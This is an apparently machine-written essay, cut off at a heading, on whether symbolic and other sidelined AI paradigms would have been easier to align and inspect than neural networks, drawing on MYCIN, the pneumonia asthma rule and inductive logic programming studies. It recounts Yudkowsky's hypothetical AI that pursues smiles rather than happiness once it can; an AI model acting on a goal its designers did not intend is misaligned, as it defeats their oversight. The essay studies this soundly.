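# Would sidelined learning paradigms have been easier to align than neural networks?

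## The question and the argument behind it

Alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue what its designers intend, and of being able to check that it does. Nearly all of the most capable AI systems today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on huge tables of numbers set by training rather than by hand. For several decades, many researchers instead built systems from logical rules, diagrams of cause and probability, or libraries of past cases, and some combined rules with a neural network. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, pushed that work to the margins in the 2010s. A common view is that alignment would have been easier if the field had stayed with the older methods, because a person can read a rule but not a table of numbers.

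### Giving a goal and checking a system

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan from the deep learning era, defines the alignment problem as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. This involves two tasks. The first is goal specification, which is stating what the system should aim at in a form it acts on. Taylor (2016) divides this task into choosing the right objective and designing a system that avoids bad behaviour even where the objective does not quite match what the designers meant. The second task is checking what the system actually aims at, preferably before anything depends on it.

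Specifying the right goal and understanding the system are separate problems. Designers could write down exactly the right goal but have no way to tell whether the system pursues it. They could also understand a system perfectly and find that it pursues the wrong goal.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, use Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, to explain why testing is not enough. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, and if they had entered a good move by hand for every position, it would have played no better than they did. But they could justifiably trust that its moves would tend to steer the game towards a win. The makers of a system that acts across thousands of settings, many of which no engineer has imagined, are in the same position with far more at stake. They cannot confirm safe behaviour in every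 setting, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that they must verify what the system is trying to do. That requires some way of examining its internals. Inspectability is how much a person can learn from such an examination about what a system will do and why.

### Why a neural network is hard to read

A neural network is a long calculation. Numbers that encode the input (the pixels of a photograph, say) go into a first layer of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own set of numbers, the weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. At the start the weights are random and the output is useless. A training program then compares the output with the wanted one and computes a single number, the loss L, that measures the error. For every weight w it works out how L would change if w rose slightly, and it moves w a little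 way in the direction that lowers L:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. This procedure, gradient descent, runs over and over on enormous numbers of examples.

Neural networks make it harder both to give a system the intended goal and to check what it has learned. Designers choose the loss and the examples, but nobody writes a goal into the network, and a network with a low loss may have learned a different goal that happened to go with a low loss in training. The weights are also unlabelled. Each weight usually plays a small part in many behaviours, and each behaviour depends on many weights, so inspecting them one at a time reveals almost nothing.

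### Four sidelined approaches

Inductive logic programming is machine learning whose output is a set of logical rules. Stephen Muggleton founded the field in 1991, and drug design soon became a typical use. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes a 1992 system that took in pairs of drugs, with the more active one marked, and facts about their chemistry. It produced rules that a chemist can read and dispute. One of them ranks drug A above drug B when, among other conditions, B has nothing attached at two particular positions and A is less flexible than B at a third.

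Probabilistic graphical models represent a subject as a graph of variables with probabilities attached. The best known kind is the Bayesian network, which Pearl (1985) introduced in *Bayesian Networks*. Each node stands for a proposition or variable, each arrow stands for a direct causal influence, and conditional probabilities give the strength of the influence. Medical diagnosis is a standard application, and Communications of the ACM listed it when Judea Pearl won the Turing Award.

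Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) traces it to Roger Schank's 1982 work on memory and to a 1983 program by Janet Kolodner that answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Later systems diagnosed faults in complex machinery or found precedents for lawyers.

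Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. The idea is as old as neural networks, but according to *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (2022) it became a formal field of study only in the 1990s. A typical early use was to repair an expert's roughly correct rules with data. For example, Towell and Shavlik's KBANN (1994) compiled the rules into the layout of a network and then refined them by training, as *CPUNeSy* (2026) describes.

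The usual dates for the turn to deep learning are 2012, when a deep network won the ImageNet image recognition contest, and 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go. *A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems* (2021) gives both dates. It also lists two weaknesses of symbolic systems that partly explain why deep learning overtook them. They reason slowly, and they handle unstructured data such as photographs, speech and ordinary text badly. Research on all four approaches has continued, though. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) describes a system that still produces logical rules, but induces them with a neural network trained on millions of synthetic formulas.

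### Who has thought the alternatives safer

The worry about unreadable programs is older than deep learning. Margaret Boden wrote in 1977 that programs should be "intelligible and explicit" if control was to stay in human hands. In 1996, Whitby wrote that the safety problems of search-based problem solvers and knowledge-based systems were "as nothing" beside those of neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that evolve solutions by mutation and recombination). Whitby called these newer programs "inscrutable" because engineers could test one on a number of cases and know that it worked, but would typically never know exactly how.

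Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave the most quoted illustration of this point. A bank uses a learning algorithm to judge mortgage applications, and the algorithm never receives the applicants' race, yet approvals for black applicants keep falling. Finding out why may be nearly impossible if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, but if it is a decision tree (a branching series of questions) or a Bayesian network, an auditor may discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born or once lived in poor areas. The example is persuasive, but it is a thought experiment in which the auditor inspects a model of modest size with plainly named variables.

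The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, questioned both of those conditions in its August 2013 survey, *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. Drawing on remarks by Boden, Whitby and many others, the survey described what it called a common view that logic-based systems are typically more transparent than statistical ones, that transparency allows extra ways of verifying reliability, and that AI's most useful methods are unfortunately among its least transparent. If so, people who care about safety should invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque ones more transparent. The survey then raised three questions and left them open.

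One question was about scale. A logical system with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but it is less clear how they would compare with 100,000 of each. At that size one can at least query the network for the probability it assigns to a claim, which one cannot necessarily do with the rules. Another question was whether "logic-based" and "Bayesian" are useful categories here, since either formalism can express the same probabilistic model of the world. A footnote added to this doubt by pointing out that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept need not be any clearer than a large neural network. The survey's last question was how much transparency depends on the system and how much on the interface through which people inspect it. This can cut against the common view, because better tools might make neural networks more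 transparent too.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued for readable internals in a discussion with sceptics, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He described an AI that had made people happy in its last 10,000 trials. Its actual goal was to produce smiles, and making people happy had been the only way to get them. Once it gained the means to produce smiles directly, it stopped making people happy. The programmers had seen its good behaviour but could not see its goal. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, objected that such a system would be very strangely designed, with a detailed model of what makes humans smile but an incredibly brittle goal. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was the programmers' failure to understand the AI, not the AI's understanding of the world.

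The two sides were closer on unreadable vision modules. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained a vision module nobody could read, and Yudkowsky was basically content with such a module so long as it made no decisions about policy. So they disagreed over which parts of a system people need to read, and how early in the design they must plan for it. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, thought much of the safety work could come later if researchers did enough of it. Yudkowsky also had reservations about old-style logic. He thought first-order logic, the standard language of rules about objects and their relations, was a poor fit for the outside world, and that Bayesian networks were a better one.

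MIRI later based much of its own research on this concern. It started a programme in 2017, and Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, described its aim as finding new foundations for optimisation that would replace gradient descent and be designed from the start for transparency and alignability. Soares wrote that a general AI built on principles like those of existing systems would be "too opaque to align in practice". MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Soares could not tell whether the cause was the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and added that the work was going too slowly for the time MIRI believed was left.

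MIRI's attempt is some evidence, though not much, that a readable rival to gradient descent is hard to build, since a strongly motivated group could not produce one in several years. It was not a test of the sidelined paradigms. MIRI wanted transparent parts of cognition "without being GOFAI" (good old-fashioned AI, the hand-built symbolic kind), and it kept the technical details private, so outsiders cannot judge what went wrong.

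Some researchers still hold this belief. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) argues that the risks of current AI and its lack of explainability confirm the need for neuro-symbolic systems as an alternative.

### The argument in five premises

Few of these writers state every step of the argument that machines with readable rules can be aligned. The argument needs five premises.

1. *A person can read the parts.* Given any single rule, probability table or stored case, someone who knows the subject can tell what it does. The drug-design rule passes this test easily.

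2. *A person can still follow the whole when it is large enough to be useful.* Readable lines do not guarantee a readable program. Pearl recalled to Communications of the ACM that when the rule-based expert systems of the early 1980s gave a wrong answer, it was not easy to work out which rule was to blame. Those systems were tiny by present standards.

3. *The symbols mean what their names suggest.* A programmer can label a variable "patient in pain", but the label does no work inside the machine. What counts is whether the variable tracks pain in patients, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that people read far too much into such labels.

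4. *Designers can write a goal in, and the system will pursue it as they intend.* Having a slot for the goal is only the start. Yudkowsky guessed, in the conversation with Amodei and Steinhardt, that getting the top-level goal function right would be 10 percent of the work. The other 90 percent would go on building the rest of the AI so that the function kept working as the system improved itself. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification, does not remove the difficulty. As Fox warned in 1993, in a passage that MIRI quotes, the guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions of use.

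5. *The system could have become capable without losing these properties.* Nusser observed in 2009 that the methods with the best predictive performance are usually hard to interpret and the interpretable ones usually limited in performance. That might be an accident of where the effort went, or it might be that any system able to do what neural networks do would be about as hard to read as their "inscrutable matrices", which is a matter of live dispute.

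The premises depend on one another. If the third fails, the fourth is also in doubt, because a goal written in symbols is only as good as the symbols. The fifth matters because a perfectly readable system that can do very little does not make powerful systems easier to align.

The claim that the old methods were "more alignable" can mean two things. The strong conclusion is that if AI had developed from these methods, alignment would have been solved or nearly so. This requires all five premises to hold for systems far more capable than any the sidelined paradigms produced. The weak conclusion, that some failures would have been easier to find, requires much less. In the mortgage case, the auditor needs a model small enough to follow and a variable for addresses that really holds addresses. Nobody has to write human values into the model, which only has to assess loans.

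The weak conclusion still needs its own support, because "easier" compares the sidelined paradigms with neural networks. It depends on how well people can inspect neural networks, and the tools for that have changed a good deal since Whitby called such programs inscrutable.

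## What it means to inspect a system

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three things people may mean when they call a model transparent. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if every input, number and step of the calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the procedure that produced the model. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton pointed out that nobody could guarantee this for a deep network.

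### A short list and a long one

Suppose a hospital sorts pneumonia patients with three rules, and a nurse goes down the list until one fits:

1. If the patient takes more than 30 breaths a minute, admit.
2. If the patient is over 65 and has cancer, admit.
3. Otherwise, treat the patient at home.

The nurse can work through this list mentally, and can also see what it will do with patients who have never come in. If the list had 100,000 rules in the same style, the size raised in MIRI's survey, each rule would be as clear as before, so the list would be just as decomposable. But a nurse who needed ten seconds per rule could spend 278 hours, or about seven working weeks, on one patient. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about very large numbers of simple rules. Lipton suggested that an unwieldy rule list could even be less transparent than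 a fairly compact neural network.

A model can also be simulatable without being decomposable. If the hospital's software replaces the medical terms with codes, so that the first rule reads "if V17 exceeds 0.4, admit", the nurse can still work out every answer by hand but has no idea what the rule is about. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as decomposable, which is true only if the definition of "simulatable" rules out coded inputs.

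A reader can't tell from either list how it was produced. A learning program may have found the three rules through a search that provably returns the smallest adequate model, or through trial and error. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tests a tree-learning method of the first kind, and limits the depth of its ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable. Simulatability therefore depends heavily on size, and logical form alone does not guarantee it.

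A decision tree can be enormous even though each path through it is short. A balanced tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions has more than a million end points, but anyone can follow one patient through it by answering 20 questions. That is enough to explain a past decision, but it doesn't show what happens to patients who take other paths. To rule out a bad decision in a situation that has not come up yet, someone has to know about all the paths. A computer can help, for example by searching the end points for any that send a patient over 90 home, but a person first has to decide what to search for.

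### The asthma rule

In the best-known case in this field, nobody had thought of the question. In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Gregory Cooper and colleagues published a comparison in 1997. Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* in 2015 and reanalyzed some of the data.

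Neural networks were the most accurate. Such predictions are usually scored by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On one dataset the networks scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, scored 0.77. On another dataset the networks led by only about 0.02.

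The project also tried a program that learned rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read what it had learned, and one of its rules was:

HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)

According to this rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. But the project wanted to use predicted risk to decide whom to admit, and a system that followed the rule would have classed asthmatics as low-risk and sent them home without that treatment.

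People caught this mistake because the rule was short and used medical terms, and because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They reasoned that the neural networks had surely learned the same pattern, since they were trained on the same patients. They knew several ways to repair a network, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatics, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy was safe. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the mistake was in a single weight, which anyone could set to zero or make positive.

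This is good evidence for the weak conclusion that some failures are easier to find in a readable model. It is also an example of a wrong goal. The word "asthma" did refer to asthma, and the rule learner predicted death among patients who received the usual care, as its designers had asked. But they wanted to know who would be in danger without that care. A person reading the rule could notice the difference. A test on held-out patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed it, because those patients had received the same care.

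The rule learner did not reveal every dangerous pattern, however. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the data contained similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which the networks had probably learned as well. Nobody knew at the time because the rule learner had produced no rules about either condition. Researchers noticed the patterns only about two decades later, using a newer kind of readable model. Someone could therefore have understood every rule in the 1990s system and still have missed two further dangers in the network. The project had to use one model to learn about another because it had no good way of looking inside the network itself. Researchers have since made progress on this.

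### How far readable models reach

The newer model is a sum of separate terms:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to a risk score (the logarithm of the odds), β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. A doctor can see from the age curve that being 86 rather than under 50 adds about 0.6 to the score, which nearly doubles the odds of dying. The doctor can correct the asthma error by deleting or redrawing one graph.

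Caruana and colleagues trained this model on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. It scored 0.857, while random forests, a strong but hard-to-read method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.846. Caruana's model had 56 terms, few enough to go through one by one. The graphs also exposed an oddity in the data, which listed a heart rate of zero for 91 percent of patients because zero was the code for "not measured or assumed normal".

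In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, designers should stop trying to explain black boxes and instead build models that people can read. An explanation added afterwards cannot be completely faithful to the black box, because then it would be the same model and nobody would need the black box. Rudin also called the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for many problems. Her main example was a list of three rules that predicted from age, sex and past offences whether a defendant would be arrested again. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score with secret workings that American courts use. She expected such cases to be common, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

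The results from Caruana and colleagues mostly support her on accuracy. In their second study, models trained on 195,901 patients, each described by 3,956 features, predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The readable model scored 0.7833 and its best rival 0.7835, a negligible difference. But the readable model had 4,456 terms. The researchers wrote that experts cannot feasibly examine every term when there are very many, and instead showed the six most important terms for each of three patients. The larger model was still decomposable, because each graph was as clear as in the pneumonia model, but no one could simulate it.

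Sorting the terms helps, but how much depends on the ranking used. A pattern that endangers a small group of patients may barely affect overall accuracy, so ranking terms by their effect on accuracy can put it far down the list. Caruana and colleagues suggested also ranking terms by the most they can change any one patient's score, which would move some of these patterns back to the top.

A more serious limit on Rudin's position is that her claim about accuracy explicitly covers only structured data with meaningful features. In the hospital tables, someone had already described each patient in columns such as age, asthma and cancer. A photograph is just pixels, and nobody has a useful three-rule list over pixels. For images, Rudin's own group built a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of stored training pictures. This makes the last step easier to follow, but a deep network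 still does the comparing. So the evidence for her position is strong for bail, loans and hospital admissions. It does not extend to systems that must find their own features in raw data, which are the systems the strong conclusion is about.

### MYCIN and the missing reasons

Even a short rule in plain medical language can leave out something its reader needs. MYCIN, an expert system built at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections using if-then rules that came from specialists, and it performed well. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes a blinded 1979 test on ten difficult meningitis cases. Each case had ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, those of five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a fellow, a resident and a medical student, and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight experts from other institutions rated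 all 100 without knowing that any came from a computer.

Evaluators judged MYCIN's choice acceptable in 65 percent of ratings. The five specialists averaged 55.5 percent, with the best at 62.5 percent, and the student scored 30 percent. MYCIN also covered every treatable pathogen. But there were only ten cases, and MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings to the best specialist's 50, so it is safer to call MYCIN comparable to the specialists than better.

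MYCIN could also explain its questions. When it asked one, the doctor could type WHY, and it displayed the rule it was trying to apply and the goal that rule served. Typing WHY again showed why it was pursuing that goal. William Clancey built a tutoring program on top of MYCIN because these explanations looked like ideal teaching material. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, he reported that the explanations could do little for a student.

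His main example is a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. Anyone can read it and predict exactly what MYCIN will do. The program did not contain the reason for the rule, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule without this reason, but a person needs it to judge whether a doctor should still withhold tetracycline from a child who will die without it. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalled writing an essay in April 1975 about why this one simple rule was so hard to understand.

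The form of the rules also hid other things. One rule required that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition looked like medical evidence, but it was there because the rule's writers assumed that children are not alcoholics. The order in which MYCIN considered hypotheses often depended on the order in which people had typed in the rules. The numbers attached to conclusions, such as 0.4 for *E. coli*, looked like degrees of belief but generally mixed probability with a judgement of how harmful it would be to overlook the disease. This matters for alignment because an auditor who looked for values only in the part of the program labelled "goals" would have missed some of the system's priorities, which were contained in these apparent beliefs.

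MYCIN's rule writers could have recorded some of the reasons behind their rules, but not all. Clancey wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a general account of how infections develop. But when he asked physicians to justify rules they themselves followed, they often could not, or did so slowly and tentatively. He also doubted that one set of rules could be both an efficient way to diagnose and a model of the disease, because doctors cannot directly confirm many of the causal steps in a patient. So the missing reasons were not all due to carelessness. A program that learns useful shortcut rules from data would also leave out the reasons, and there would be no rule writer to ask for them.

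### What readers do with a readable model

Even if a model is small, its terms are clear and its reasons are obvious, people still have to make use of what they see. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether they do in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. The presentation varied only in whether the model used two features or eight and whether its weights were visible.

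The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom got no model. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights were better than the others at guessing what it would predict (p < 0.001). But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did (p = 0.5). On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

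To test whether people would catch the model's mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the bathrooms alone contributed $1.05 million to its predicted price. Surprisingly, people who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who saw a black box (p = 0.003), even though they were in the best position to spot the mistake. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, had the same result.

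In the third experiment, participants had to estimate every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. This suggested that people had been too busy with the numbers to notice the strange apartment. The fourth experiment tested that idea with a red message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. People who saw the weights did worse again when there was no message, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference when there was one. In the first two experiments, people did worst on ordinary apartments when they saw the weights of the eight-feature model, so even eight numbers seem to have been too many for people in a hurry.

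The participants were lay people doing a small paid task with one simple model, and doctors or professional auditors might do better. In similar experiments with learned logic programs, reading the program sometimes improved people's performance and sometimes harmed it. The study also contains important evidence in favour of transparency. The researchers could design the misleading apartment because they could read the weights, and they thought such a case would have been harder to find in a black box. Readability therefore helped the researchers look for failures, but it hindered the participants, who used the model case after case. An auditor who examines an AI system before release is in the researchers' position, while a supervisor who approves its decisions all day is closer to the participants' and should not count on readable internals alone.

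### Checking without understanding

If people read badly, perhaps a computer can do the checking. Mathematics now has an extreme example. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step against fixed rules of logic.

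The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved, assuming set theory, never to accept a faulty proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) described a further run in which an independent checker found no errors in any of the 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on.

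None of this required anyone to understand the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." At ten seconds a line, a person would need more than 23 working years just to read the code. Ordinary prose doesn't help much either. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge's written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein used several AI models to draft a human-readable guide, which has reached 265 pages and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

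Some of the bulk was avoidable. On November 25, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. They also posted a "readable edition" of 300,000 lines. Evidently the shortest version of an argument is not always the easiest to follow, so size is only a rough guide to whether a person can understand something.

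A Lean proof can be hard to understand even though its logic is explicit, with no unlabelled weights and an exact definition for every symbol. The same could be true of a large AI system built from logical rules. A computer might confirm every inference while the designers had little idea what the system was doing.

A prose summary may not close the gap. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on another AI result, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By this account, the Lean proof does not match the written proof that accompanies it, so checking the code does not support the written proof. This resembles Rudin's objection to explanations of black boxes, although here the explanation is of pure logic.

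Checking without understanding could still be very valuable for alignment. If a computer could prove that a system will never do a certain harmful thing, people would have much less need to be able to read the system. But the Riemann hypothesis is unusually well suited to this kind of checking, because its statement is short and mathematicians agree on what it means. Nobody has a comparable statement of "this system does what its designers intend". In the pneumonia project, proving that a program correctly ranked patients by their risk of death under the usual care would not have fixed the asthma problem.

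## Inductive logic programming

Of the four sidelined approaches, inductive logic programming (ILP) seems the most likely to produce something a person can read. Its examples, prior knowledge and output are all written in the same language of logical facts and rules.

### The task

An ILP system starts with background knowledge B, the facts and rules that someone supplies in advance. It also needs positive examples E⁺, which the learned rules should imply, and negative examples E⁻, which they should not. It then looks for a hypothesis H, a set of rules, such that

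B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻

where ⊨ means "logically implies". Cropper and Dumančić illustrate this with four people, of whom only Alice is happy. The background knowledge has six facts:

legoBuilder(alice), legoBuilder(bob), estateAgent(claire), estateAgent(dave), enjoysLego(alice), enjoysLego(claire)

The positive example is happy(alice), and the negative examples are happy(bob), happy(claire) and happy(dave). An ILP system can learn this rule:

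happy(A) ← legoBuilder(A), enjoysLego(A)

The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and", so the rule is that people are happy if they build Lego for a living and enjoy it. This fits all four people. It is a poor theory of happiness, and much of ILP's appeal is that anyone can see that by reading the rule.

B contains no statement that Bob dislikes Lego. ILP systems usually treat anything they cannot derive from B as false, including true facts that somebody forgot to enter. If Bob enjoys Lego but nobody recorded it, the system will learn the same rule, and the rule will be wrong about Bob.

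### How Popper searches

Popper is an ILP system that Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel introduced in 2021. They named it after Karl Popper, the philosopher who thought that science advances by refuting theories. Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo (2025), in *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming*, describe its loop, which has four stages:

1. *Generate.* A general-purpose solver proposes a hypothesis of a fixed size that breaks none of the constraints collected so far. Popper begins with the smallest size and moves up when it runs out of candidates.
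2. *Test.* Popper runs the hypothesis on the examples. If it implies at least one positive example and no negative ones, Popper saves it as promising.
3. *Combine.* Popper looks for the smallest set of promising hypotheses that together imply all the positive examples. If it finds one, it stops considering anything larger.
4. *Constrain.* Popper uses the result of the test to rule out other hypotheses. If a rule implied no positive example, adding conditions to it cannot help, so Popper bans every more specific version. If a rule implied a negative example, dropping conditions cannot help either.

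In the Lego example, Popper can first try three rules with one condition each. "Lego builders are happy" is right about Alice but wrong about Bob. "People who enjoy Lego are happy" is wrong about Claire. "Estate agents are happy" does not cover Alice, so Popper rules out every rule that contains the estate agent condition. That eliminates two of the three possible rules with two conditions and leaves the correct one, "Lego builders who enjoy Lego are happy."

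The combine stage matters when a single rule isn't enough. To define "grandparent" using only "father" and "mother", Popper needs four rules, one each for the father's father, the father's mother, the mother's father and the mother's mother. Each rule covers some grandparents and nobody else, so Popper can find the rules separately and then combine them.

If Popper finishes its search, it has proved that no smaller hypothesis in its search space fits the examples. Gradient descent on a deep network comes with no comparable guarantee. But Popper's guarantee only concerns fit to the examples. The asthma rule fitted its data too, and a search over larger programs could also return one with an aim nobody intended.

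### Whether people learn from the rules

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three grades of machine learning. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches its hypothesis to people, who then do better than they would have by studying the data alone. ILP systems are strong learners by design. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that ultra-strong learning should be a central objective for AI systems that do science.

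*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported the first test of Michie's highest grade. The participants were 43 cognitive science students who knew some logic and Prolog, a programming language made of logical rules. They saw facts from an invented chemistry and had to work out a relation called "exothermic". They were not told that it had the same structure as "grandparent".

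Twenty-two students tried to find the rules defining a relation themselves, and one succeeded. The other 21 scored an average of 1.76 out of 7 on questions about the relation. After reading the rules that an ILP system called Metagol had learned, they averaged 5.24 (p < 0.001). A separate group of 21 read the rules without first trying to find them and averaged 4.33, not significantly different from 5.24 (p = 0.119), so practice alone does not explain the first group's gain.

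This is good evidence that people can use a rule they could not have discovered. But the rule was correct, and the questions tested only whether the students could apply it. Someone checking an AI system also has to notice when a rule is wrong, as the people in the pneumonia project did.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that reading machine-learned rules can also make people worse at a task. They first ran three trials with noughts and crosses and saw no consistent effect, which they attributed partly to adults already knowing the game. They then disguised it as the Island Game, in which a player wins by controlling all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations are exactly those of noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

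Ninety people recruited online played, and the researchers analysed the 58 whose first scores were middling. During training, half of them saw only which moves were right. The other half also got explanations, in words and pictures, based on the rules an ILP system had learned. Everyone faced 15 positions before training and 15 afterwards, each winnable in one, two or three moves.

The explanations made no difference when a player could win in one move. They helped with two-move wins (p = 0.028), but with three-move wins, people who had read them did worse than before (p = 0.005).

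The two-move rule is easy to state: make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none, where a pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full. Ai and colleagues suggest that a rule helps people only if they can hold it in mind and apply it with less effort than working out the answer directly. Ai and colleagues estimated from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that the online group could manage about two clauses and a group of students about four.

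These limits are rough. The researchers estimated them from the same people whose results they were trying to explain, and the performance analysis included only nine students and found no significant effect. Still, seven clauses is worryingly few for anyone hoping to supervise a large AI system by reading its rules. But participants had about an hour for the whole experiment, and an auditor with weeks and good software could do better.

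Friendlier wording might help, but it may not be enough. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that explanations written by large language models were not yet enough to teach people an active learning strategy. These models have improved a lot since then.

### Predicates without names

Some ILP systems can invent predicates, which means that they define new properties or relations that no person supplied. This makes programs shorter. The four rules for "grandparent" become three. The first is:

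r(X,Y) ← new1(X,Z), new1(Z,Y)

Here r is "grandparent" and new1 is the invented predicate. The other two rules define new1 as holding between X and Y if X is Y's father or mother. With new1, three rules are enough for any number of generations, whereas without it "great-grandparent" takes eight rules and an ancestor ten generations back would take 1,024.

A reader soon sees that new1 means "parent", but the learner does not supply that word. In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving 78 students programs for four family relations, some with the invented predicate and some without it. Some students saw the names "father" and "mother", and others saw the meaningless labels q1 and q2.

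The researchers expected the shorter programs to be easier, but in general they were not. The invented predicate seemed to help only with "great-grandparent", where it saved the most rules. Even there, it seemed to help only students who saw meaningless labels and had to answer the questions before naming the relation, and the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.09).

Students who could name a relation did much better. For "ancestor", the 32 who named it correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, while the 39 who gave a wrong name averaged 3.08. The researchers point out that the causation could run either way, since students who can answer the questions may also find it easier to think of the name. In a pilot study, though, some students wrote names for the predicates on their question sheets before answering, without being asked.

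Students often gave the wrong names even to simple relations. Twenty-three of the 78 misnamed "grandparent", often too narrowly, as "grandfather" for example. Someone who makes that mistake can read the rest of a program confidently while wrongly assuming that the relation excludes grandmothers.

Predicate invention therefore makes ILP a little more like a neural network. The learner forms its own concepts, and people have to work out what they mean. An invented predicate is still much easier to study than a weight, because it has an exact definition that a reader can trace back to "father" and "mother". But if hundreds of invented predicates build on one another, tracing them takes a long time, and some may match no concept that people have a word for. Designers can keep every symbol familiar by forbidding invention, but the programs are then much longer.

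### Learning ethical principles from cases

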